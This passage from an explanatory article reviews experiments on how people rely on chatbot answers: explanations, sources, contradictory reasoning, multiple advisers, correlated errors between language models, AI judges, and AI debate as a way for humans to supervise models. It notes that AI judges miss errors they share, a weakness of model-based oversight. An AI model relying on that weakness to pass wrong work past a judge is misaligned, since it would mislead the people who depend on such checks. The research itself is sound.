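The reminder didn't clearly help with a second task, guessing how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. In this task, leaving out the answer meant leaving out the last step of the calculation. With that step missing, people moved towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but they also moved towards helpful advice only 67% of the time instead of 91%. Their d' was about 0.3 either way, so they had become more reluctant to use advice without getting better at judging it.

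### Contradictions inside one answer

Shaw and Nave's experiments did not settle whether an answer without an explanation is as persuasive as one with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues came close to testing this in August 2024, in a study published as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, generated the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search tool.

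| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Some d' values are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Most people would have chosen many of these wrong answers without Theta.

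People accepted answers without explanations almost as often as answers with them, so over-reliance doesn't require a fluent explanation. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. The links added about half a minute to each question with a wrong answer, and people who opened one still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

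Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, but people usually overlooked them or accepted the answer anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

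*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people relied less on inconsistent answers. Reliance fell more among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

Asking the same chatbot again seems to achieve little. In a smaller study, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then revisit them using prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

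### Several answers side by side

Showing several answers at once should make disagreement easier to notice, but people don't always treat it as a warning. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people who saw several responses from a language model compared them for consistency, but seeing them made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the system. Some participants welcomed the disagreement, especially when they had asked for advice, perhaps because it seemed to show a wider range of knowledge.

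Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people predictions from one, three or five AI advisers. The tasks included guessing someone's income from a short profile. The advisers were simple statistical models that were wrong 30% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. People were more accurate with a small panel than with one adviser, but a larger panel didn't improve accuracy further. When the advisers mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter made people less inclined to follow the majority, while wide disagreement confused them.

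In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make sensible use of agreement between AI assessments. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers made the advice right 75% of the time, whether or not the assessments agreed.

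When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more, including when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Following agreement was more reasonable than it looks, because agreement is normally some evidence that an answer is right, and participants couldn't know that here it wasn't. But ignoring disagreement is the opposite of what the second view predicts. Mishra and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a conflicting second opinion did lower people's reliance on an AI, by about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

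### Why two models can make the same mistake

How much agreement should reassure people depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions. But a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and both may have learned from the same outdated page. If p is the error rate of each chatbot and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

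share of questions both get wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the chatbots always fail together. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4% of questions. Over 1,000 questions, the first chatbot makes 100 errors, and the second exposes some of them by disagreeing:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | First chatbot's errors exposed | Total disagreements | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
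|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 | 110 | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 72 | 6.9% |

The middle row uses a measured average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models classify 1,000 items and found correlations between their errors ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

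How much models' errors overlap depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 leading models, found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right, but a user would still have to work out which one.

If a question has more than two possible answers, two models that both get it wrong may still contradict each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. So as chatbots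 improve, a second one will have fewer errors to catch but may also catch a smaller share of them.

The same problem affects AI critics, which are models that check another model's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

Choosing a second model from a different family, such as one from another developer, helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 downloadable models to judge claims, and measured the models' verdicts partly from their internal activity. By one such measure, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from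 different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family, and a second measure showed no improvement. Each model's own accuracy mattered more than its family.

A second chatbot can still help the traveller decide what to check. Suppose asking it takes 15 seconds, and she spends two minutes checking each disagreement and catches 80% of the errors among them. With a correlation of 0.39, 1,000 questions would take her 470 minutes, and she would catch 44 errors, or one about every 11 minutes. If she checked every answer herself, she would catch 80 errors but spend 25 minutes per error caught. Using the second chatbot is faster, but she would still miss more than half the errors, most of them in answers on which both chatbots agreed.

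### Hearing both sides

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It is also a good test of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because one of the models is arguing for the right answer, so distrusting both doesn't help.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

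People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to a single adviser. When the single adviser was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in about 63% of sessions. About half of the people who had a correct answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50%. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers had made sure that about half the people held a false belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the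 debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

These gains fit the second view, since people did better when they had to weigh two answers than when they got one. They are also more encouraging than the results for contrasting explanations, perhaps because debaters can rebut each other. But the single adviser was unusually bad. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is wrong 9% of the time will be right 91% of the time. People in both experiments fell well short of that, though their questions were probably harder. Debate is therefore most useful on questions that chatbots often get wrong.

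People can't yet leave the judging to another AI with much confidence. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Would people keep them switched on?

People tend to dislike the methods that make them think. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the forced pauses more complex than seeing the suggestion at once. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the pauses, so the users who most need them may gain the least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and the risk that too much friction can make people perform worse.

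Bo and colleagues found that people considered GPT-4o's advice less helpful in all three altered forms. Leaving out the answer also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own guess. The reminder added almost no time.

Debates take far longer. Each session in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes and raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, so each additional correct judgment took roughly 160 minutes. The traveller would have done better to spend two minutes on the embassy's website.

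None of these experiments tested whether people would leave such a feature on for weeks. People would probably tolerate it better if it interrupted them only occasionally, and Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict. A chatbot could consult a second model in the background and pause only when the two disagreed. With the error rates and average correlation used above, it would pause on 11% of yes-or-no questions, and its original answer would be wrong in half of those cases.
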